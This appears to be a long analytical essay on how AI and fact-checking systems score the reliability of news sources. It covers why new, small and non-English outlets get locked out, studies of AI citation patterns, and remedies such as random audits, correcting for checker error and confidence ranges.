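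In X's Community Notes system, users write and rate notes on one another's posts. Contributors can write a note confirming that a post is accurate, and they wrote 2,981 of these on the posts in the study, but X's software does not display such notes under posts. A scoring system that learned only from displayed notes could therefore record only errors, and accurate reporting could not raise a source's score.

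### Fewer checkers since January 2025

The supply of professional fact-checks has begun to shrink. In *2026 census*, the Duke Reporters' Lab's yearly count, Ryan (2026) found that more than 30 fact-checking projects stopped during 2025 and ten opened. On June 1, 2026, 437 projects were active, in 116 countries and 70 languages. The United States had 61 at the end of 2025, India has about two dozen and Australia has four.

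Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its US programme of paying fact-checkers to review posts on Facebook and Instagram. Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday* reported the end date, and Community Notes replaced the programme. Ryan's list of later losses includes *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column, which the paper dropped after its writer, Glenn Kessler, left in July 2025, and Logically Facts, based in Ireland, which closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

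In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, according to Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026). Meta's professional fact-checking programme officially continues there for now, but Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reports that Meta has suggested it could end. Notes are a poor replacement so far. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

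The cuts have also changed which subjects get checked. Climate science and historical claims lost the most coverage in 2025, according to iMEdD Lab. Weights based on 2024's checks would be wrong for 2026, because fact-checkers are now less likely to examine a climate claim.

AI has made some checks much faster, which could make up for part of the loss. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, but only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, and people still choose which posts to ask about. Software can also pick the claims, but *Show Me the Work* (2025), which draws on interviews with fact-checkers, warns that automated claim detection may magnify existing biases in selection.

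### Agreement as a substitute for checking

A system that scores sources by agreement, as truth-discovery programs do, lets existing trust decide the verdict as well as which claims get one.

Suppose a system uses one trusted outlet as its reference, and that outlet is right nine times in ten. Each question has two possible answers, and the sources make their mistakes independently unless one copies the other.

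| Source | True accuracy | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A site that copies the reference | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| A source that is never wrong | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The new outlet | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The copying site ranks first because it repeats the reference's mistakes. The source that is never wrong loses a tenth of its score because it is right where the reference is wrong. The new outlet is as accurate as the reference but scores well below it. Using several independent references would reduce these errors.

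*Reliability Scoring Approach for Content Sources* (Farnsworth, 2018) proposes a mechanism that adds another disadvantage. A program gives every source an initial score, picks two articles at random and compares their facts. It then adjusts only the score of the source that already had the lower one.

Choosing the articles at random avoids one kind of selection, but the adjustment lowers only the score of the lower-ranked source. Suppose the new outlet starts at 0.50, the equally accurate established one has 0.90, and they contradict each other on ten points. Each is right on about five. If every disagreement triggers the adjustment, the new outlet loses points ten times, including the five or so times it was right, and the established outlet loses none. The source with the highest score can never lose points, because every other source ranks below it.

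### The true exclusive

The damage is greatest when a small outlet reports something important before anyone else. Suppose the new outlet's reporter obtains a document showing that the regional hospital will close in March. A week earlier, the established outlet reported that the hospital would stay open. The program finds a conflict and lowers the new outlet's score. A month later, the health ministry confirms the closure and the established outlet reports it, but the new outlet's score stays lower unless the program rechecks the original comparison.

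Often the larger outlet has published nothing on the subject. If a program counts that as disagreement, every exclusive lowers the new outlet's agreement score. If a tenth of the new outlet's claims were exclusives, its score would fall from 0.82 to 0.74. A program that ignores unmatched claims neither lowers nor raises the score for exclusives, so an outlet that publishes mostly exclusives stays near its default, as it would in Knowledge-Based Trust.

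Human checkers also treat a lack of credible corroboration as evidence against a claim. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that it formed part of the case in 60 of Full Fact's 112 checks. One check concerned a picture of a satellite that an Iranian missile had supposedly brought down. Full Fact pointed out that nobody had reported such an attack, and that companies and governments would probably have detected the debris.

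Other sources' silence is strong evidence against a story only if they would probably have reported it were it true. Let *c* be the chance that they would have, and assume they would never report a false story. Their silence then multiplies the odds that the story is true by 1 − *c*. Suppose a story is 90% likely to be true, so the odds are 9 to 1. If *c* is 0.99, as it might be for a satellite, silence cuts the probability to about 8%. If *c* is 0.05, because only one reporter attends council meetings, the probability stays at about 90%.

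A fair program would therefore need to estimate *c* for each story, perhaps from how many other outlets usually cover the same council. It could also look for evidence that doesn't depend on other newspapers, such as the council's minutes.

Existing trust can affect a human verdict more directly. In 18 of the 112 checks, the evidence included the track record of the account that shared the content. This is reasonable when the aim is to decide whether a picture is fake. But if a scoring system then adds the verdict to the same account's record, it counts the earlier errors twice.

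### Estimating the missing verdicts

Statisticians have developed several ways to learn from selective labels, mostly for courts and hospitals. A developer of a scoring system would need them even to compare two default priors, because the old system influenced which claims have verdicts. Testing which prior better predicts those verdicts may therefore not show which prior is better. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system comes from the system the new one is meant to improve.

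*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for a single estimate: the recorded facts must explain which cases were selected, apart from chance, and every kind of case must have a real possibility of selection. If the person choosing saw more than the record contains, the data supports only a range of answers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when nothing is missing from the record. They propose filling some of the gaps with cases on which experts consistently make the same decision. For news, that would mean trusting checkers' shared sense of which claims are not worth examining. This would work if the checkers knew their subject, but otherwise it would copy their prejudices.

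Another approach compares people who differ in how many claims they choose to check. Suppose an organisation divides incoming claims at random between two checkers, so that each receives 1,000 claims, 48 of them false. The first checks 900 and finds 47 errors. The remaining 100 could all be true or all be false, so the overall error rate must be between 4.7% and 14.7%. The second checks 300 and finds 40 errors, which leaves a range from 4% to 74%. Because the two received similar claims, the first checker's results can be used to estimate how many errors the second missed.

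Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City in this way, and their corrected programs made more accurate predictions. Newsrooms rarely assign work at random. If only one checker reads the new outlet's language, that person gets all of its claims, and there is no other checker to compare them with.

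A program can also predict the missing verdicts from the known ones, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* does. This assumes that unchecked claims resemble checked claims with the same recorded features, which good results on checked claims do not establish. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of patients hospitalized after cardiac arrest, found that models that performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes could still make drastically different predictions for the rest.

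*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead asks experts to guess how patients with unknown outcomes would have fared. An experienced local editor could probably also make useful guesses about unchecked claims. The editor would have to judge claims without seeing the outlet's name, or the guesses might just reflect its reputation.

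Publishers may also change their behaviour in response to the scores. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies systems where a published model influences the people it scores and outcomes appear only for those who score above a threshold. A publisher who learned that checkers skip routine claims could become careless with them, and the old estimated 2% error rate would no longer hold.

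The most cautious approach is to report the range that the evidence allows. Suppose checkers examine all 100 contentious claims in the earlier example and no routine ones. They find 30 errors, so the outlet's overall error rate could be anything from 3%, if every routine claim is true, to 93%, if every one is false. Assuming that routine claims are wrong no more often than contentious ones cuts the upper limit to 30%, but the checkers haven't tested that assumption because they examined no routine claims.

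*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses these ranges to estimate the risk of large losses, and ranks the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. In the example, the first few routine checks would remove a lot of uncertainty. If checkers examined 50 routine claims at random and found one error, a 95% confidence interval for the routine claims would put the outlet's overall error rate between about 3% and 13%.

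## Non-English and marginalised outlets

A new outlet in a language that few fact-checkers and raters can read could take longer to build a track record than an equally accurate new outlet in English. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI systems cite outlets from outside English-speaking countries, but interpreting their figures requires deciding what share of citations would be fair.

### Under-represented compared with what?

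Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, measured how often five AI systems cite news sites. English-facing outlets, which publish in English or come from countries whose press mostly does, made up 26.8% of the sites but had 40.1% of the traffic and received 61.9% of the citations.

All other outlets therefore received 38.1% of the citations, about half their share of sites (73.2%) and about two-thirds of their share of traffic (59.9%). The shortfall is slightly larger still when measured against population, because only about one person in five speaks English.

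But the questions behind these citations were mostly in English. If 80% were in English, only 20% were in the other outlets' languages, yet those outlets received 38% of the citations. The same data would then show them as over-represented.

Using traffic as the yardstick means assuming that existing popularity is fair, while counting outlets gives a one-person site the same weight as the BBC. Using population doesn't account for whether anyone in a place is reporting the news. For a system that aims at accuracy, the best comparison is probably with the amount of reliable reporting available.

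Suppose the new outlet publishes 80 accurate articles about the district council in a year and the established outlet publishes 20, but the new outlet gets only 2% of their combined traffic. If an AI system gives the new outlet 30% of the citations on council matters, the outlet gets 15 times its share of the traffic but less than half its share of the accurate reporting. To compare citations with accurate reporting, researchers would have to check the articles of little-known outlets, which hardly anyone does.

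### Small, non-English and marginalised

An outlet's size is separate from its language. A weekly in rural Ohio may have few readers or staff, but American raters and fact-checkers can read it. The Spanish newspaper *El País* is very large, and was one of the ten news sources that OpenAI's models cited most in a 2025 study.

A marginalised outlet serves people whom others have long excluded or disbelieved. A Native American newspaper can be marginalised even if it publishes entirely in English, and a Russian state broadcaster is not marginalised in Russia. Although some outlets are both non-English and marginalised, a study that counts languages or countries can't measure how AI systems treat marginalised outlets.

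### Local news in Latin America

Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, compared the news sources that search engines and language models find for the same questions. They had a program write a question about each of 1,901 events from April and May 2025 that involved at least one of nine Latin American countries. They sent the questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four language models with web search, making 49,207 requests.

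The researchers varied the language of the question and the apparent location of the user. "Local" users appeared to be in the country where the event took place and asked in Spanish, Portuguese or French. For these users, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. All four language models returned a smaller share of domestic outlets.

The table shows how far each model's domestic share was above or below the search engines' average, in percentage points.

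| Model | Local language, in the country | Local language, in the US | English, in the country | English, in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +1.5 | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | −4.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 | +2.1 | −7.6 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +1.8 |

Local people asking in their own language were the only group to whom the models consistently returned less domestic news. For everyone else, some models returned more and others returned less.

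The search engines' domestic share of 41.3% is lower than that of the Google News front page, where earlier research cited by Kerche and colleagues found that domestic sources made up 88.9% of the total in Brazil, 78.3% in Mexico and 63% in Colombia. These figures are hard to compare because a front page can favour domestic stories, while 771 of the 1,901 events involved more than one country. For example, one question was about an American judge who had barred deportations of Venezuelans from south Texas, and a Texan newspaper might well be closer to that story than one in Caracas. The comparison between models and search engines is more reliable because both answered the same questions.

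The results on diversity were mixed. Kerche and colleagues measured the effective number of outlets, which is 1 divided by the chance that an outlet picked at random from one answer matches one picked at random from another. If every answer drew evenly on the same 20 outlets, the figure would be 20.

For local users asking about events in one country, the effective number of outlets was 24 for Google, 45 for Yahoo and 54 for Bing. GPT-4o mini (16) and Perplexity (18) were below all three, while Claude (29) and Grok (42) were above only Google. Grok also showed fewer domestic outlets than the average search engine. For questions in English from the United States, the models had at most 45 effective outlets and the search engines had at least 80.

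All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so current systems may behave differently. The measurements also differed slightly, because Kerche and colleagues counted every page that three of the models retrieved but could see only the pages that GPT-4o mini cited.

Few of the study's conditions resemble the new outlet's. The researchers used Spanish, Portuguese and French, which are among the world's most widely spoken languages, and they queried Haiti in French, although most Haitians mainly speak Creole. They also left out events with fewer than five mentions in the news database they used, which would exclude a council decision that only one newspaper covered.

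### Citations and traffic

Carragher and Carley instead asked whether AI systems spread their citations over fewer outlets than readers do. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which regulators use to assess mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of the market shares, with each share expressed in percent. Ten outlets with 10% each give an index of 10 × 10², or 1,000. If one outlet takes 40% and the other nine divide the rest equally, the index doubles to 2,000.

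In the median country, citations were more concentrated than traffic, by a factor ranging from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. Citations were more concentrated than traffic in 51 to 65 of 76 countries, depending on the system. Some extra concentration may be unavoidable because an AI answer cites only a few sources.

Popularity only partly explains which outlets the systems cited. The most-cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The rankings of outlets by two AI systems had a median correlation of 0.65. Carragher and Carley calculate that the correlation would be about 0.26 if the systems resembled each other only because each partly followed traffic. The systems therefore seem to share preferences beyond the one for popular newspapers that Schuster and colleagues found.

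The citation counts come from Ahrefs, a marketing-data company whose panel of questions is mostly in English and weighted towards the United States. This bias could account for much of English-facing outlets' 61.9% share of citations. It is less likely to explain the concentration of citations, because when Carragher and Carley looked only at English-facing outlets, citations were still more concentrated than traffic in 14 of 16 countries.

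Small outlets are also largely missing from the underlying list of news sites, which the researchers compiled from Wikipedia and its sister database, Wikidata. The list included 54% of the corporate outlets in a British directory and 9% of the independent ones. The 9% figure may be low partly because the directory includes many community radio stations. An accurate measure of how AI systems treat independent outlets would need a fuller list.

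### Questions from real users

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) used questions that people had chosen to ask on AI Search Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI systems. The data covered seven weeks between March and May 2025. About 9% of the 366,087 citations were to news outlets.

| Company | Share of news citations going to its 20 most-cited outlets | News outlets cited | Gini index |
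|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 707 | 0.83 |
| Google | 31.9% | 881 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 1,430 | 0.77 |

Reuters alone received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press another 12.2%.

The Gini index runs from 0, when every outlet gets the same number of citations, to 1, when one outlet gets nearly all of them. Perplexity's citations were more unequal than Google's by this measure, although Perplexity cited over 500 more outlets and relied less on its top 20. Many of the extra outlets had only one or two citations, which raised the index. A small outlet would presumably rather have one citation than none, so a lower Gini index is not always better for it.

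Concentration may also have improved quality. Of OpenAI's citations to outlets with quality ratings, 96.2% were to high-quality ones, compared with 92.2% for Google and 89.7% for Perplexity. These figures exclude unrated outlets.

Yang also describes an audit of Microsoft's Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. Copilot answered the same questions in several languages and relied heavily on British and American sources in all of them, so an English-only panel can't explain the result.

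### Snapshots and loops

All three datasets record which outlets AI systems retrieved or cited. They contain no trust scores and don't follow the same outlets long enough to show whether early citations lead to later ones, so the concentration they show could come from either a fixed preference for Reuters or a growing one.

To find the loop described earlier, researchers would need to measure each outlet's trust score, exposure and number of scored claims repeatedly. They would also need random checks of its accuracy to tell luck from quality. If two equally accurate outlets started with different exposure and the gap in their scores persisted or grew, that would be evidence of a loop.

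A company could test this more convincingly by having its system cite a random half of 200 little-known outlets a few extra times. If those outlets had more citations and more scored claims than the other half months later, the added exposure would be the cause. Van de Rijt and colleagues ran a similar experiment with donations to Kickstarter projects.

Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they may soon get better records. Kerche and colleagues note that the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, which gives approved researchers the right to request data on systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism.

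The loop may be weak at the step where citations bring traffic. Carragher and Carley estimate that ownership of American news traffic would become a third more concentrated if all search traffic passed through Google's AI Overviews and followed their citations. But they cite an estimate that people click only about one in twenty AI citation links, and they leave whether traffic follows citations to future work.

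### Which languages have ratings

A developer might try to avoid the cold start by buying commercial ratings. Yang used a set of ratings combined from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and other lists, and the results give some indication of that set's coverage by language.

The three companies' top-20 lists contain 40 different sites. Seven publish mainly in languages other than English, and four of those had no quality rating: the Spanish sports paper *AS*, the Russian business site RBC, and the Chinese portals 163.com and Sina. Three of the 33 English-language sites had none. Seven sites are too few for a firm estimate, but the unrated ones are among the biggest news sites in their languages, so raters who have not scored them are unlikely to have scored a village newspaper in a language with few speakers.

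If the pattern holds more widely, a system that scores every unrated site 0.50 will give that score to most non-English outlets but few English ones, even though language is not part of the rule.

Gaps in the lists can also hide the problem from researchers. Yang recognised a site as a news outlet only if it appeared on one of several existing lists, so an AI system could have cited the new outlet many times without adding to the count of news citations.

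### Wikipedia's rules for sources

Wikipedia has applied general rules about sources for two decades, in hundreds of languages. Its editors are supposed to rely on independent, published sources with a reputation for accuracy. At a 2026 panel reported in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia at 25*, a history professor named Mintz said Wikipedia "is more reliable because of procedure rather than prestige." But the panel also discussed how the preference for secondary sources limits coverage of groups that academic publishers have neglected. Because editors need published sources, what they can cover depends on earlier decisions about whose work to publish.

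English Wikipedia also keeps a list of verdicts on particular outlets, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. It includes only sources that editors have repeatedly discussed, and a note at the top says that it is not a general list of good and bad sources. In May 2023, only 12 of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions had such a list. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) proposes a statistical model that can estimate reliability in any language.

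Some sites that English-language editors consider untrustworthy still appear in other editions, especially sites aimed at smaller communities. Copying the English verdicts would be quicker, but the English list isn't enough to tell whether those editions have missed a bad source or their editors know the source better.

For Art+Feminism's *Unreliable Guidelines* (2021), Berson, Sengul-Jones and Tamani analysed the guidelines on reliable sources in the English, French and Spanish Wikipedias and talked with people who train new editors. In their account, a small number of self-selected editors have great influence over which sources count as reliable, and translations of the guidelines tend to put Western forms of knowledge at the centre. Their interpretive method can explain how the rules exclude sources, but it doesn't show how many reliable sources editors have rejected.

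Oral knowledge is at an even greater disadvantage. *Wikipedia's Enlightenment Problem* argues that editors usually treat only written, published material as verifiable, which leaves out much of what indigenous peoples and other oral cultures know. Some volunteers have responded by recording folk songs, riddles and local histories, then uploading and transcribing them on Wikimedia's sites, as Sufi (2025) describes in *How citizen archivists in South Asia confront the online marginalization*. A recording lets others check what a speaker said but can't confirm that the speaker was right.

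A news-scoring system would have the same problem. Suppose the new outlet and the established outlet are both right nine times in ten, but 30% of the new outlet's claims concern land disputes and rest on what village elders remember, with no document to confirm them. Only 2% of the established outlet's claims are of this kind. If checkers count every unconfirmed claim as an error, the new outlet's measured accuracy will be 63% (0.7 × 0.9) and the established outlet's will be 88% (0.98 × 0.9).

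Checkers could instead leave such claims unscored. The new outlet's measured accuracy would then return to 90%, though the outlet would take longer to build a record. A dishonest publisher could also avoid being marked wrong by attributing made-up claims to unnamed elders.

### Can a rule without prejudice be unjust?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a hearer to give the speaker too little credibility. Her main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in 1930s Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape, despite clear evidence of his innocence.

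Fricker doesn't count it as testimonial injustice when a hearer makes an honest mistake, such as doubting someone for good reason who turns out to be telling the truth. Prejudice is different because the person who holds it resists evidence against it.

On this definition, a rule with a = b = 1 does not wrong the new outlet. The outlet gets 0.50, far below the 0.90 it deserves, but an English-language newcomer would get the same score, and the formula responds to evidence about both outlets in the same way.

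Prejudice can still enter through the verdicts. Suppose a checker dislikes the ethnic minority that the new outlet serves and wrongly marks a fifth of the outlet's true claims as false. The outlet's measured accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.72. The formula processes these verdicts correctly, but the system passes the checker's prejudice on to every user. A language model's learned default, or a metadata prior fitted to biased ratings, could also carry prejudice into the system.

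The land disputes are harder because every checker could be fair-minded. Elizabeth Anderson, in "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions" (2012), argues that injustice can also come from unequal access to the signs of credibility. If employers and courts judge people by their grammar, those who were denied schooling will seem less credible, even to a listener with no prejudice. Similarly, if a colonial government refused to register a community's land, a rule that accepts only registered titles will count the missing title against the community's newspaper.

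Whether this counts as testimonial injustice depends on whether the term requires a prejudiced hearer, as it does in Fricker's original definition. Anderson's account better describes what can go wrong in a scoring system, where many people each contribute a small part of the judgment.

Fricker also discusses people whom nobody asks, because others assume in advance that they have nothing reliable to say. Lock-out has the same effect on an outlet, although bad luck can cause it without prejudice. But if a designer learns that lock-out falls mainly on outlets serving one group and doesn't change the rule, the designer can no longer call it an innocent mistake.

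Fricker thinks a hearer who suspects prejudice in a credibility judgment should raise the speaker's credibility to compensate. A scoring system could do this for outlets that serve marginalised groups, but any fabricator could then claim to run such an outlet. For hearers who can't tell how much to adjust, Fricker suggests withholding judgment or looking for more evidence. That advice suits a scoring system better, because checking an outlet's claims helps honest new outlets without helping fabricators.

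### Weak supply and captured media

Part of the gap may come from a shortage of local reporting to cite rather than from trust, because some countries have few newsrooms. In the Latin American study, the domestic share of news generally rose with the number of web addresses registered under a country's own ending, such as .br for Brazil. Only Brazil and Argentina had an average domestic share above 50% across the search engines and language models.

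Supply could explain these differences between countries, but it doesn't explain why local users got less domestic news from language models than from search engines, since the same articles existed in both cases. Supply also depends partly on exposure, because an outlet that systems seldom show earns less from readers and advertisers and can afford fewer reporters the following year. A single measurement can't show how much of today's weak supply results from low exposure in the past.

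The other reply is that local outlets may be government-controlled. Carragher and Carley found no general preference for state-controlled media on the English-language panel. They then used the AI Search Arena data to examine questions in a country's own language and citations of that country's outlets. Relative to their traffic, state-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial ones of similar size. Their share of citations was 16.7% when users asked in the national language and 6.0% in English.

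Russia and China account for most of this effect. They supplied 58% of the 2,961 citations, and some of the other 14 countries had only a few dozen each. Still, not every additional non-English citation is a gain for neglected voices, because some go to the most powerful publisher in the country.

The models are also trained on government text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. When asked in a country's language, models described its government more favourably if that government had more control over the media. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also examined a large public collection of Chinese training text. In it, 1.64% of the documents closely matched articles that the state had scripted or curated, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese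 Wikipedia.

A developer could therefore have good reason to give some domestic outlets less weight. But a low default for a whole country or language would also penalise independent newspapers that contradict the government. Some publish from exile, and a study that assigns outlets to countries by domain registration may not count them as domestic.

Scoring each outlet separately would be fairer, but it might not catch state text. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and both commercial and party newspapers in China print scripted articles. A program that judges claims by agreement could count these copies as independent confirmation.

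## Testing unknown sources without first trusting them

In the lock-out model, one score determines both whether readers see a source and whether anyone checks it. A system can separate the two decisions by leaving an unknown outlet out of its answers while still sending some of the outlet's claims to a checker. The outlet could then build a track record before any reader relied on it.

### Random audits

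In a random audit, the system picks claims at random from every source it can find, regardless of score. An outlet locked out after one unlucky error gets as many checks as any other, so the lock-out is no longer permanent. Every claim also has a known chance of selection, which inverse-probability weighting requires.

The cost depends on the precision required. After *n* random checks of a source with accuracy *A*, the 95% margin of error is roughly

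1.96 × √(A(1 − A) / n)

If a source is right nine times in ten, it takes about 35 checks to estimate its accuracy to within 10 percentage points. Auditing 10,000 unknown sources this way would take 350,000 checks. Full Fact writes at most ten full checks a day, so it would need about 96 years.

A coarser question needs fewer checks. Suppose the system only has to decide whether a site is more like the new outlet, which is right 90% of the time, or a content farm that is right half the time. Starting from even odds, each correct claim multiplies the odds in the site's favour by 1.8, and each error divides them by five. If checkers stop when the odds reach 18 to 1 either way, a site passes if its first five claims are correct and fails if its first two are wrong. The test takes about eight checks on average for an accurate outlet and six for a farm, so ten thousand sites would take roughly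 70,000 checks. It wrongly fails about 3% of accurate outlets and passes about 5% of farms. A site that is right three times in four fits neither description and could pass or fail.

Online markets also separate good traders from bad ones fairly quickly. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to the records of eBay sellers who listed their first item in March 2011. After 25 sales, which produced about 17 ratings, the chance of correctly identifying a seller as high or low quality was above 95%, even though buyers were reluctant to report bad experiences. Like the coarse audit, the model assumes only two types of seller.

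A small audit can also replace a guessed default prior with a measured one. Suppose checkers examine two random claims from each of 1,000 randomly chosen unknown sources. If 80% of the claims are correct, the default level is 0.80. If both claims are correct for 73% of the sources, the variance of the sources' accuracies is 0.73 − 0.80², or 0.09, and the formula for a designer following Hume gives a strength of about 0.8. The audit takes 2,000 checks, and because it picks unknown sources at random, the average isn't skewed toward sources that someone had a reason to check.

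A publisher can cheat a random audit by padding a site with trivial facts. The outlet in the earlier example published 1,000 claims, 48 of them false. If it added 9,000 correct weather readings, its error rate would fall from 4.8% to 0.5%. Checkers can prevent this by sampling contentious and routine claims separately. Publishers can also exhaust the audit budget by registering many domains. Registering 1,000 costs $20,000 and creates 1,000 more sites to audit. Grouping sites by owner, where the owner is known, would reduce the number of audits needed.

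An audit is the most direct remedy for the new outlet because it doesn't depend on the outlet having readers or a famous name. But the checker must be able to read the outlet's language and get the council's minutes.

### How accurately AI systems check claims

AI could make hundreds of thousands of checks affordable, and it has improved quickly. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five older models on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. In *SciTrue* (2026), the newer GPT-5.5 scored 84.5 and 97.4 out of 100 on two tasks in a contest to check scientific claims.

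News is harder to check because the evidence may be only hours old. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, usually within a day of publication. The top four were right more than 90% of the time, but the best systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points when they had to answer without options.

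The chatbots answered 79% of questions in Hindi correctly, compared with between 89% and 91% for the other five language services. They wrote and reasoned well in Hindi but often found the wrong pages, and cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Across all languages, failures to find the right source caused over 70% of errors. Suzgun and colleagues expect worse results for outlets that search engines index less thoroughly than the BBC, and the new outlet is certainly one of them.

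Some models also judge the same claim differently in different languages. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 1,500 claims in eight languages, and every model did best in English. The smallest, Llama-3B, had an area under the curve of 0.86 in English and 0.52 in Arabic, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell true Arabic claims from false ones, so the model contained much of the necessary information but did not use it in its answer.

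Ahmad and colleagues then adjusted that internal activity to resemble the pattern for English, which closed 75% of the average gap. The method requires access to the model's internals, and this study used 750 translated claims for each language. All eight languages are widely spoken, so the results provide little evidence about languages with few speakers.

Results are worse for smaller languages. *AfrIFact* (2026) found that language models could not reliably verify claims in ten African languages, although examples and further training helped considerably. In *ORBIT* (2026), small models that read images and text performed almost at random when the evidence was in Javanese, Welsh, Māori or Tigrinya. Larger models may do better, but developers should test them in each language before using their verdicts to score newspapers in that language.

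A publisher can also plant misleading evidence for the checker to find. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, altered the evidence for 190 claims and tested models in English, German, Greek and Romanian. Misleading edits cut the English accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B from 80% to 17%. Accuracy fell more in languages with less training text, and translating Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much but not all of the gap.

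### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

An imperfect checker can still produce a fair score if the system knows how often it errs. Let *u* be the share of true claims that the checker marks true, and *w* the share of false claims that it marks false. A source with accuracy *A* then has a measured accuracy of

M = A × u + (1 − A) × (1 − w)

and the system can recover the real one:

A = (M − (1 − w)) / (u + w − 1)

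Suppose *u* is 0.85 and *w* is 0.80 in English, and both are 0.60 in the new outlet's language. If an English outlet and the new outlet are each right nine times in ten, their measured accuracies would be 0.79 and 0.58. Without the correction, every accurate outlet in the second language would get a lower trust score because the checker is weaker in that language.

The correction makes each check less informative. A margin of 10 points would take about 154 checks per source in English and 2,340 in the other language, compared with 35 from a perfect checker. At an assumed ten cents a check, auditing 10,000 sources would cost about $154,000 in English and $2.3 million in the other language. Few month-old outlets have published 2,340 checkable claims. If *u* and *w* add up to 1, the checker does no better than chance, and more checks won't help.

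People would also have to measure *u* and *w* in each language, using claims whose truth they had established themselves. Measuring each to within 5 points would take about 440 claims in English and 740 in the new outlet's language. Asking a second AI model takes less work but is less reliable, because two models that make the same mistake will agree with each other. When Wack and Warren had Perplexity review a sample of Grok's verdicts, it confirmed 149 of 177 "true" verdicts and 142 of 178 "false" ones.

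The checker's error rates may be different for the new outlet, even if they were measured in the right language. If the checker tends to mark a story false when it finds no second report, it will make more mistakes on an outlet with many exclusives than on the average newspaper. For council news, paying one local person for eight checks may be better than running hundreds of automated ones.

### Ranges instead of single scores

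Few audits will examine 35 claims from every source, so the system should record how much evidence each score rests on by storing a range that has a 95% chance of containing the source's true accuracy. With a = b = 1, the ranges are as follows.

| Source | Record | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outlet today | Nothing checked | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| New outlet after an audit | 32 of 35 correct | 0.89 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
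| Established outlet | 180 of 200 correct | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Known poor source | 10 of 40 correct | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.40 |

The system can then rank sources by the lower end of the range when it chooses them for a sensitive answer, such as a medical one, which puts the unchecked outlet last. To decide what to check next, it can use the upper end, which puts the same outlet first because it has no record.

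Ranges take almost no computation, but they cover only the uncertainty from having few checks. If checkers choose suspicious claims or misread the language, more checks will narrow the range around the wrong value. Also, each time a fabricator registers a new domain, that domain gets the widest range and so the highest priority for checking. This wastes some of the checkers' time but doesn't show the fabrications to readers.

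### Trying the uncertain source

Choosing by the upper end of a range is a standard solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best results so far may never discover a better one. The solution is called optimism under uncertainty because it favours options that might turn out to be good.

Suppose two sources both score 0.80, one with 79 correct claims and 19 errors, the other with three correct claims and no errors. An upper-confidence-bound rule ranks each source by the highest accuracy that is still plausible. If that is the level the true accuracy has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the source with the long record gets 0.86 and the other gets 0.99, so the rule picks the source with the short record. A cautious rule would instead use the level the true accuracy has only a 5% chance of falling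 below. It would compare 0.73 with 0.47 and pick the source with the long record.

The percentage can't stay fixed forever. The new outlet starts with an upper level of 0.95, just above the established outlet's 0.93, but a single error would cut it to 0.78, and the rule would stop choosing it. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer's well-known version from 2002 avoids this by adding the following bonus to each option's average:

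√(2 × ln N / n)

Here *N* is the total number of trials across all options, and *n* is the number of trials of this one. While the system tries other sources, *N* grows and *n* stays the same, so this source's bonus slowly rises until the system tries it again.

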